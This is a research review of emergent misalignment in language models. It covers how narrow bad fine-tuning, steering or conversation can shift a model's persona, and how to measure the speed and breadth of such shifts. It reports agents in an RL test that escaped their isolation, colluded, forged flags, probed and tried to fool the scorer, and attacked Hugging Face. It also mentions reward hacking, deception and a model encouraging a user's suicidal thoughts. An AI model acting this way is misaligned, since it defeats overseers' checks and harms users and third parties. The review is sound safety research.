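The earlier coin-flip experiment is harder to explain if the network only predicts text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task even while it was writing the user's message. Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions, made from five liked tasks and five disliked ones, and swapped which task went with heads, so a preference for the word "heads" can't explain the bias. The pretrained version mostly lacked the bias, so post-training must have produced it.

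Under the shoggoth view, the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences and may arrange the coin's result to suit them. Under the operating system view, post-training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits so broadly that they also appear in other characters, including the user. Marks and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the network has learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the Assistant's way, which would make the preference a feature of the plot rather than of any character. A router might also produce the same bias by selecting a user character whose coin lands conveniently.

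The experiment isn't enough to choose between these explanations, because the bias matches what the Assistant already prefers. A consistent preference that the Assistant doesn't share, found in text outside conversations, would be evidence against the operating system view, since there would be no character for the preference to come from.

Other evidence is just as ambiguous. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on making anthrax, again outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. This could reflect the Assistant's values or only a filter. They also cite a study in which under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new, many of them related to behaviors such as refusing requests and correcting false statements. But even a few new features could matter a great deal if some of them controlled which character speaks.

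### What long reinforcement learning might add

Even if the Assistant is the only source of goals, it needn't be based on a person. Marks and colleagues cite research showing that features for chatbots and computer-controlled video game characters are often active while an assistant talks to a user. Pretraining text contains more and more writing about earlier AI assistants, which later models can build on. Over several generations, "an AI assistant" may become a detailed concept based less and less on any human type. People could still learn to recognise it, but their experience of other people would help them less in understanding it.

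Long reinforcement learning could change the character further. Suppose a model is rewarded for finishing difficult tasks, and a small deception sometimes helps. Training might replace its honesty, but it might also keep the concept and gradually loosen it until a convenient half-truth no longer counted as a lie. The model could then call itself honest without contradicting itself, yet mean something different by the word than we do.

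An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about the motives of a model built for long, difficult tasks. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular security hole and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and private reasoning.

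About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concludes that their main motive seems to have been to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

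Students also try to find out how an examiner marks, so this motive is human in the sense that people recognise it at once. But a student usually wants the mark for something else, such as a university place, and it isn't clear what these agents wanted a passing score for. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how to cheat, which we would call loyalty in people.

The agents' private reasoning often sounds human too. Several were thrilled to discover the others, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Their efforts to tamper with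 records were almost always aimed at the automatic scorer. This mix of excitement, loyalty and cheating might be described as a recognisable character.

The agents' instructions told them to capture flags, so the task itself gave them a reason to care about passing. We therefore can't conclude that reinforcement learning gave them a new goal. METR's evidence about their motives also comes largely from what they wrote in their reasoning, and the investigators had to use other AI systems to analyse much of it.

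Still, reinforcement learning could easily encourage such a motive. It rewards whatever satisfies the scorer, so a model that tries to find out what the scorer checks will often do better than one that doesn't. Looking at what training rewarded may help more in predicting such a goal than asking what sort of person the Assistant resembles. METR could not test this idea because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

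## Why might recruiting a whole concept change behaviour suddenly?

The worry is that a goal built from a ready-made concept could change quickly and on many subjects at once. The argument that the change would be broad is separate from the argument that it would be quick.

### One speaker behind every answer

The argument about breadth is one of the two explanations of emergent misalignment that Nadaf tested. In this explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is writing. If a developer fine-tunes a model on bad mortgage advice, its advice about wild mushrooms becomes dangerous too, because the model now writes both as the same reckless speaker.

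The effect needn't involve bad character. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had fewer states.

On this account, the effect of an example depends on what it reveals about the speaker. A wrong answer to a maths problem may show only that the speaker is bad at maths. But if the model can tell that the answer is wrong, the speaker looks more like someone who is lying. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards evil.

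The rival explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that misalignment spreads as a by-product through weights that different subjects share. The shared persona subspace is already evidence for the inference account. The two accounts' predictions also differ when a developer spreads a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects. A hundred bad answers about money could come from a generally reckless person or from someone who is hopeless only with money. Twenty-five bad answers each about money, medicine, sport and code almost rule out the second person, so the inference account predicts more misalignment. Under the accumulation account, one might expect spreading the examples to dilute the effect. Nadaf found that spreading them over four subjects increased broad misalignment. Neither merging the weight changes from separate subjects nor training on an equally varied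 mixture of harmless data could explain the full increase.

The accumulation account could still be partly right. Nadaf's harmless fine-tuning also made misaligned answers more probable, though the model rarely wrote them. If Costa and Vicente are right that harmful training can damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, some of the breadth may have a cause that neither account covers.

In a stronger version of the inference account, the character is easy to move because nothing holds it in place. Nadaf tested this by tracking how fast a measure of error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Normally it rises with the square of the distance. If the character could move freely, the error would rise with a higher power and so would barely rise at first. The exponent was 2.001 along the persona directions and 2.002 along random ones. The method can detect a higher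 exponent, since it correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial case with a flat minimum. The persona directions also had about seven times the total curvature of random ones, meaning that error rose faster along them overall.

So the character is stiff, meaning that a small movement has a comparatively large effect. Sudden change is therefore still possible, but the way probabilities respond to evidence may explain it better.

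### How steady evidence produces a jump

Imagine a model that allows for only two kinds of assistant, a careful one (C) and a reckless one (R). If x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, Bayes' rule gives:

log [P(R | x₁…xₙ) / P(C | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(R) / P(C)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | R) / P(xᵢ | C)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how much more probability the model gives to a reckless speaker than to a careful one after the examples. The right side starts with the log prior odds, which are the same measure before the examples. Each example then adds a log likelihood ratio, which is positive if a reckless speaker would be more likely than a careful one to write it.

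Suppose the prior odds of "reckless" are 1 to 10,000, because the developers have already trained the assistant to be careful. Suppose also that each example favours "reckless" by 2 to 1. Each example then doubles the odds, which adds about 0.69 to their natural logarithm.

| Examples | Log odds of "reckless" | Probability of "reckless" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.21 | 0.01% |
| 7 | −4.36 | 1.3% |
| 10 | −2.28 | 9.3% |
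| 13 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 17 | 2.57 | 93% |
| 20 | 4.65 | 99% |

If the model answers as the reckless speaker with these probabilities, a tester who checks it after seven examples will find about one reckless answer in eighty and may put it down to chance. After ten more examples, more than nine answers in ten will be reckless. The first seven examples raised the log odds exactly as much as any other seven, so behaviour can change suddenly even when the log odds rise steadily.

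The prior odds determine how many examples come before the jump. If they are 1 to 10,000, the reckless speaker becomes the more likely one after fourteen examples, and if they are 1 to a million, after twenty. In both cases, the probability climbs from 10% to 90% over six or seven examples, because the steepness of the climb depends only on how strong each example is. If a developer suppresses a character more thoroughly, the model looks safe for longer, but the climb is equally steep.

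If every subject depends on the same speaker, the answers should get worse on all of them at around the same time, though some questions will reveal a reckless speaker more readily than others. A sudden change isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from one in which bad answers are a by-product of overlapping weights. Their frequency could follow the same S-shaped curve if the overlap steadily raised their log odds. But the amount of overlap would probably differ between subjects, and so would the timing.

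### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the examples as independent evidence, but examples in a fine-tuning dataset rarely are. Once a model has been trained on thousands of insecure programs that all follow the same pattern, another one adds very little evidence about who wrote them.

It also allows for only two speakers. Marks and colleagues point out that incorrect medical answers could come from a sarcastic person as well as a malicious one. A more important omission is the person who is reckless only with money. If this person and a generally reckless one would write the financial examples equally often, training on those examples alone would make both more likely without changing the odds between them. How far the bad behaviour spread would then depend on which of the two had the higher probability under the model before training.

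The last assumption is that training acts like conditioning, meaning that the model updates its probabilities on each example as Bayes' rule prescribes. Some evidence suggests that it roughly does. The same persona vectors track a trait whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning, and Marks and colleagues take this as a reason to regard the changes in training as conditioning. They also cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. These statements were enough to make the model answer in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

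Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, still differs from Bayes' rule. A second pass through the same examples adds no new evidence, but it moves the weights again. The size of each adjustment also depends on a learning rate that the developer chooses, and Bayes' rule has no such setting.

These differences could make a change more abrupt. Suppose the log odds of "reckless" were a single number that gradient descent adjusted to make the training examples more probable. The update from each example would then be proportional to how much that example raised the probability of "reckless" under Bayes' rule. At a probability of 0.01%, an example that favours "reckless" 2 to 1 raises it to 0.02%, a difference of 0.0001. At 30%, the same example raises it to 46%, a difference of 0.16. The update would be about 1,600 times as large, so the log odds would change slowly for a long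 time and then speed up. A real network has billions of weights and no single number that sets these odds, but this simplified case shows that the cause of a change in behaviour needn't itself change steadily.

### Prompts and steering

Prompts provide a cleaner test, because a model can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave chat models up to 128 examples of how a persona would answer yes-or-no questions. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. As the number of examples grew, the models' answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

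The researchers also steered the models towards or away from each persona. They describe the combined effect with one equation:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b represents the prior log odds, and the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the models' behaviour. In the equation, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence. The exponent makes each example count for less than the last, so the equation no longer assumes that the examples are independent.

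That discount can make the change more gradual. If α were 0.5 in the worked example, the reckless speaker would become the more likely one after about 177 examples, and its probability would rise from 10% to 90% between about the 102nd and the 271st. The curve would still be S-shaped, but few people would call the change sudden.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The equation predicted almost as accurately how many examples the persona would need to take over.

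Since steering and examples add up in log odds, steering that has almost no visible effect on its own can make the jump happen after far fewer examples. Suppose steering raised the prior odds of "reckless" in the worked example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Without any examples, the model would still be careful about 99% of the time, and a short safety test could easily miss the difference. After seven examples, however, the probability of "reckless" would be 56%, compared with 1.3% without steering. Earlier training might have the same effect if it also shifted the prior.

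Bigelow and colleagues studied fairly small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and mostly used questions with two possible answers. The equation fits averages over many questions better than individual answers, and it stops working when the steering is too strong. Another model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. The experiments support the Bayesian account of prompts and steering, but extending it to fine-tuning still depends on the analogy between training and conditioning.

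### A jump during fine-tuning

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, observed jumps during fine-tuning, though in a model's choice of words and not in its goals. They trained small models to finish ten sentences with a particular word instead of a close synonym. In one sentence, about an orphan watching other families through a window, the target word was "longing" and the competing word was "yearning". SmolLM-360M's preference between the two barely changed for nine steps. Then the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step.

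The researchers also found that the gap between the two words' internal scores rose by only about 0.009 during the jump, much as it had in earlier steps. They conclude that the jump arose where the model turns scores into probabilities, not from a sudden reorganisation of the model. In another small model, Pythia-70M, some words jumped even though the researchers had frozen the vectors that represent words, so changes to those vectors can't have caused the jumps.

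This looks like the worked example but supports it only weakly. A rise from 0.5 to 0.95 takes the log odds from 0 to 2.9, so the log odds jumped too. The gap that moved smoothly was a different quantity, which Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated from word vectors scaled to the same length. The model's actual scores also depend on the vectors' lengths.

Even for a simple choice between synonyms, the change can be sudden or gradual depending on the word, the model and the method of training. The probability of "purpose", in another of the ten sentences, rose gradually from the first step. With LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, none of the words jumped in SmolLM-360M, but all ten still jumped in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers can't explain this difference.

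### The Waluigi effect

An informal argument that a model's character can change suddenly predates the experiments on emergent misalignment. In *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post* (2023), the blogger Cleo Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Nardo called the intended character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters.

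Part of the argument is that a model needs a great deal of information to represent a trait such as honesty or politeness, but very little more to represent a character who lacks it. Training that has picked out a character in detail has therefore already supplied most of the information needed to pick out its opposite. Text also tends to mention rules alongside people who break them. For example, an online forum that bans discussion of pink elephants probably has users who have been discussing them.

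Nardo also conjectured that a model which slips into the waluigi will tend to stay there. A rude character can be polite when it suits them, so a polite reply is only weak evidence that the model is playing a polite character. A rude reply almost rules out the polite character, who would almost never write one. Nardo's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in some conversations turned hostile and did not become friendly again.

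This differs from the worked example because the evidence is so uneven. Suppose a reckless speaker gives a harmful answer half the time, and a careful speaker gives one only once in 10,000 answers. A single harmful answer would multiply the odds of "reckless" by 5,000. If those odds started at 1 to 10,000, the probability would jump from 0.01% to 33%. The cause would then change as suddenly as the behaviour, with no slow build-up beforehand.

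However, commenters on the post found a mistake in the claim that a long conversation must end with the waluigi, because good answers are evidence for the luigi. One commenter imagined a luigi who always writes "A" and a waluigi who writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. If the two start out equally likely, each "A" doubles the odds for the luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a "B" is at most 50%. Another commenter replied that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so evidence for the luigi can't build up forever. Nardo agreed that this limit favours the waluigi but conceded that the change isn't inevitable.

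The claim that a bad character never turns good again is also doubtful. Fiction has plenty of gruff people with kind hearts, and one commenter found that ChatGPT went back to behaving well after a single bad answer. Another expected the problem to mostly disappear once models had read enough conversations in which an assistant makes a small mistake and corrects it. Several readers were unconvinced by the section on reinforcement learning from human ratings, and one called it by far the weakest part.

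*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to the post, disputes its central claim for simple properties. It argues that training for a property won't make the opposite easier to bring out if the training data already contains both. Emergent misalignment doesn't test this claim directly, because it follows training on bad examples, not good ones. But if a character's opposite is easy to bring out, that would help explain why a few bad examples can change a model's behaviour so much.

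### Legs in place of antennae

In biology, too, an existing structure can appear in a new place within a single generation. In fruit flies, a homeotic mutation in the gene Antennapedia can make legs grow where the antennae should be. The fly already has the genes for building legs, and the mutation only activates them in the wrong place. But a fly with legs on its head is at a disadvantage. New uses for existing structures that lasted, such as the use of feathers for flight, usually took many generations of refinement, while natural selection removed versions that did the animal more harm than good. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset includes no such check. If every training example is about mortgages, training won't penalise a model that starts giving deadly advice about mushrooms.

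## How sudden and how broad are the changes seen in experiments?

If all of a model's answers come from one speaker, a little bad training could make the model reckless on many subjects at once. Researchers have seen fast changes and broad ones, but the apparent speed depends heavily on what they measure, and the bad behaviour seldom spreads evenly.

### How many steps does it take?

Testing a model only before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how quickly it changed. Researchers have to save copies during training and test each one. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that its misalignment started late and then developed quickly.

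The speed of the change depends partly on the training method. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and saved a copy of each model every ten steps. They tracked how far each model's activations moved along seven directions, including ones for honesty and power-seeking. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, this movement built up over about 60 steps, roughly half of a run. When they trained all the weights, it reached its full size within ten steps. A count of steps therefore means little unless we know how much of the model each step could change. Harmless fine-tuning also causes some movement of this kind, so the movement isn't the same as misbehaviour.

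Nadaf also found an early change, using a log-probability margin, which needs no judge. The model gets a question with two ready-made answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned, and the researcher computes how probable the model finds each:

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code for 375 steps and averaged this margin over a set of questions unrelated to the training data. By step 20, about 5% of the way through training, the margin had risen by 37.4 nats (natural-logarithm units), about 95% of its total rise of 39.5 nats.

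But most of this change had little to do with bad character. The teaching version of the same code raised the margin almost as much, by 34.5 nats in 20 steps. A misaligned answer can also become far more likely and still be much less likely than a good one, and after 375 steps the models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers only 2 to 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. For most of the model and dataset combinations they tested, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. On such a curve, each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, and there is no threshold at which misalignment suddenly jumps.

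This is good evidence that when a model learns its bad examples slightly better, it usually becomes only slightly more misaligned. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a model changes. The graph for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and risky financial advice plots the final losses of training runs, not successive moments in one run. Loss can also fall quickly, and in some of the runs it soon levelled off, so a model could move most of the way along a smooth curve in a few steps.

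### A recovery after forty examples

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states, along with a matching change inside the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether these results would hold if they made a model misaligned, repaired it and made it misaligned again.

They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer written by GPT-4o. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. They also tried the opposite order. They trained a single, very small LoRA adapter in one setup and larger adapters throughout the model in another. To test for broad misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked.

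Misalignment rose soon after the risky training began. When Rao and colleagues switched to training on safe advice, misalignment dropped sharply within about 40 examples. A second round of risky advice did not bring it back. The change looked very abrupt, and it also seemed to protect the model against later bad training.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make a repaired model misaligned again. They don't establish how length produced the original result. The model may, for example, have learned to write longer answers that the judge happened to score well. An answer's length is poor evidence of whether an adviser is reckless, so the recovery after forty examples is only weak evidence that a model's character can change that fast. This objection applies less to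 the initial turn towards misalignment, because that came before the model had seen any safe answers.

Rao and colleagues also looked for the internal transition by measuring how sharply the adapter's weights changed course during training. If vₜ is the list of weights at step t, the measure is:

turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have doubled back. In the first round of risky training, it spiked near step 200, with no corresponding change in misalignment. The spike didn't return in later rounds. The measure rose and fell in waves whether the model was getting better or worse.

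This counts against treating the spike as the moment when a model turns bad, though mixing two setups weakens the comparison. The spike comes from the setup with one small adapter, while the misalignment scores come from the setup with larger adapters. Similar waves were reported in both setups, however. All of this work used one model, and most of it used one dataset.

### How a pass mark turns a slope into a jump

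Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 out of 100. This cutoff can make a steady change look sudden.

Suppose that a model's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that training steadily lowers the average. As the average falls from 70 to 50, the share of answers scoring below 30 rises from almost nothing to about 2%. As it falls by the same amount from 40 to 20, that share rises from 16% to 84%. Someone who saw only the shares would think that the model had barely changed at first and then changed suddenly. Rao and colleagues cite a similar argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who showed that some apparently sudden gains in the abilities of language models looked smooth on a continuous scale.

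Real judges can exaggerate the effect because they tend to give round scores. Across 2,100 answers from one misaligned model, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20, which counts as misaligned, or 30, which doesn't. If 80% of a model's answers scored 30 and half of those dropped to 20, the misalignment rate would rise by 40 percentage points while the average score fell by only 4 points.

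Nadaf's experiment of steering the original model with the persona subspace allows a comparison between the two kinds of measurement, because Nadaf recorded both the average alignment score and the misalignment rate at each strength:

| Strength of steering | Average alignment score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 90.9 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 79.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 61.5 | 19.8% |
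| 0.30 | 38.8 | 45.4% |

At a strength of 0.20, the average score had fallen about a quarter of the way, but the misalignment rate had risen only an eighth of the way, so the cut-off made the change look more delayed than it was. However, the average score fell by more at each step (3 points, then 11, 18 and 23), so only part of the acceleration came from the cut-off.

A second cut-off, for coherence, can make a model seem to recover when it hasn't. At 0.50, the next strength Nadaf tried, the misalignment rate fell to 5.4%, but fewer than 5% of the model's answers were still coherent enough to count, and 87% of those were misaligned.

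Moving the alignment cut-off can also change the size of a result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares misalignment before and after a later phase of training in 75 runs. The same scores give an average reduction of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off, so the choice of cut-off affected the size of the change much more than its direction.

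Pass-fail results can still show that bad training made a model worse, but they are much less suited to showing when, especially if researchers report only the rate. Publishing the average score and the full distribution of scores at each saved step would take almost no extra work, because the judge has already produced the scores.

### Broad, but patchy

Misbehaviour can spread far beyond the training subject without appearing in every conversation. Nadaf's main misaligned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on average. These answers appeared in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and in some groups nearly half of the answers were misaligned.

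The other 25 groups may not all have been safe. Nadaf sampled many answers to the eight standard questions but only about 12 to each of the rest, counting all three training runs. If a model gave misaligned answers to a question 10% of the time, a sample of 12 would contain none of them more than a quarter of the time. The true number of affected questions is probably higher than 58, though the differences between questions are too large to be due to chance alone.

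A measured rate of broad misalignment can include narrow behaviour. A model trained on reckless financial advice may answer a general question with the same kind of advice, and a judge will count it as misaligned. When Nadaf removed answers on the training subject in another experiment, the rate fell from 33.7% to 22.6%, so about a third of the apparent broad misalignment was the trained behaviour appearing in answers to general questions.

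The effects also spread unevenly between subjects. Training on risky financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, while training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11. We might have expected more similar effects if both kinds of training simply strengthened one reckless speaker. But Nadaf had only 15 medical and 28 financial items for this test.

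Zhang and colleagues found that part of this unevenness was predictable before the bad training. They recorded the original models' activations on each test question and used them to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning. The activations accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. Some questions seem more vulnerable than others because of how the original model represents them. The rest of the variation may come from the training data, since different datasets affected different questions.

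### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Many kinds of training can cause broad misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect advice in many fields and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking could cause broad misbehaviour in production reinforcement learning, which developers use to build their products. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) produced it with facts that were each harmless but together implied a certain persona.

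Researchers have usually measured these effects with the same short lists of questions and a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues built a more detailed test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up information and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For every model and dataset, they removed test items on the training subject, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, was not tested on writing malware.

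For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test prompts can explain the results.

Some models misbehave more than others to begin with. To allow for this, Domingues and colleagues divided the increase in each behaviour by the largest increase still possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

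Suppose a model gave deceptive answers to 60% of the relevant items before fine-tuning and 77% after. The increase would be 17 points out of a possible 40, a shift of 0.425. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves on every item.

The average shift over all datasets and behaviours was largest for Ministral-3-14B (0.565) and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B (0.001), with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable than smaller ones. Qwen3.8-27B's architecture may explain its small shift, because LoRA reached the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The small shift is therefore not strong evidence that newer models resist the effect.

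The size of the shift varied almost as much between behaviours as between models. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its shift in deception was 0.425. Deception showed the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets. Help with weapons of mass destruction changed least, with no model's average shift above 0.176. The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70% of the items, so the figures for deception don't mean that honest models became deceptive.

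Domingues and colleagues then compared these profiles with the usual misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions. The rate correlated with the overall amount of change at 0.84, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced a rate of zero on the usual questions, so a developer who used only those questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

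These results fit better with the mixture of characters and tones that Wang and colleagues found than with a single villainous character behind every answer, since a deceptive speaker needn't also be a bigot. Alternatively, training may affect the same character in every case, and some tests may reveal it more easily than others.

Some of the apparent misbehaviour may also reflect lost ability. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. A model that makes things up may have lost the knowledge it needs to answer correctly, rather than become less inclined to be truthful. But Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and had an average shift of only 0.217, so lost ability can't explain all the differences. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much the profiles would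 vary between runs.

### Change without any training

A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without any change to its weights. Lu and colleagues studied this persona drift by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models. They ran 100 conversations on each of four themes: coding, writing, emotional problems and philosophical questions about AI. They measured how far each reply lay along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the normal assistant from other characters.

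The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in emotional and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. In a separate case, Llama 3.3 70B gradually left its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

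The models' position on the axis depended mainly on the message they had just received, so the change was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Models stayed near their usual character when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation, and moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature or confessed something personal, such as that their hands had shaken badly in a pottery class.

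A single message may therefore be enough to cause a large shift, and a practical request might bring the model back. But people usually build up to painful confessions, so the latest message also reflects the conversation before it, and the researchers can't fully separate a sudden reaction from a gradual one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites evidence from Li and colleagues (2024) that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

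Lu and colleagues also tested whether a shift in one exchange would affect the next. They told a model to play one of 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then asked it an unrelated harmful question, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. The further the first reply lay from the normal assistant, the more likely the model was to give a harmful answer to the second question. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.

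Harmful behaviour depended on which character the model took on, as well as how far that character was from the assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant's character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, while the new character determines how likely it is.

### Fast, broad or both

The fastest changes in these experiments were in the models' activations and log-probabilities rather than their answers. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the activations finished moving within ten steps, and the log-probability margin that Nadaf measured had made most of its rise by step 20. But harmless fine-tuning also moves the activations, and training on the teaching version of the code raised the margin almost as much, so neither change is good evidence of a sudden turn towards harm. Domingues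 and colleagues found broad but uneven changes, and because they tested the models only before and after training, their results can't show how quickly those changes happened. Persona drift can be fast, and it affected answers to unrelated harmful questions, but it doesn't necessarily outlast the conversation.

The best examples of changes that were both fast and broad are Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek run and the first round of risky financial advice in Rao and colleagues' study. In both, misalignment on general questions rose over a short part of training, though the pass mark in Rao and colleagues' study may have made the rise look steeper than it was.

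None of these studies tracked many separate behaviours through the same training run, so we don't know whether deception, discrimination and dangerous advice start to rise together, as they should if they all come from one speaker. Researchers could find out by running the EMERGE tests on copies of a model saved every few training steps and reporting the judges' average scores alongside the rates.

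## Do measurements give warning before behaviour changes?

A fast, broad change in a model would be less worrying if developers could see it coming. Some measurements shift gradually before a model's answers get worse, but they are useful as warnings only if developers can recognise them in time. Someone who already knows when a model turned bad and searches hundreds of measurements will probably find one that rose shortly beforehand.

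To use a measurement as an alarm, researchers must decide what level counts as dangerous before they know how training will turn out. They also need to know how often the alarm misses a bad model, how often it goes off for a good one, and how much time a warning gives them to act. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished model, work out what to measure, and then look for it in copies saved earlier in training.

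### Hidden progress in small networks

The idea that a sudden change can build up unseen owes a lot to research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new examples right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They found that the trained networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. They then defined progress measures, which track how far this method has developed, and applied them to the whole of training. The method had developed gradually while the networks still relied on memorised answers.

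So a network's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the network. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the method the trained network used before they knew what to measure, which nobody could have done halfway through the first run. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't require analysing the particular task, although they reveal less about what the network is learning.

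It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models, which learn from far more data and make fewer passes through it. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which attention to grammatical structure formed inside a language model before its score on a grammar test improved. But that was an early sign of an ability, and measurements might show such signs for new skills without showing any for new goals.

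### A feature that rises before the answers change

The best-known candidate for an early sign of misalignment is the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. In both cases, the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the models' misalignment score was still 0%.

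Wang and colleagues found that the feature responded to a smaller share of bad data than the answers did. One would expect this if the odds of a bad character can rise a long way before it takes over the answers. However, they compared separate models at the end of training rather than one model at successive points in training, so the feature might still rise at the same time as the answers when all the data is bad.

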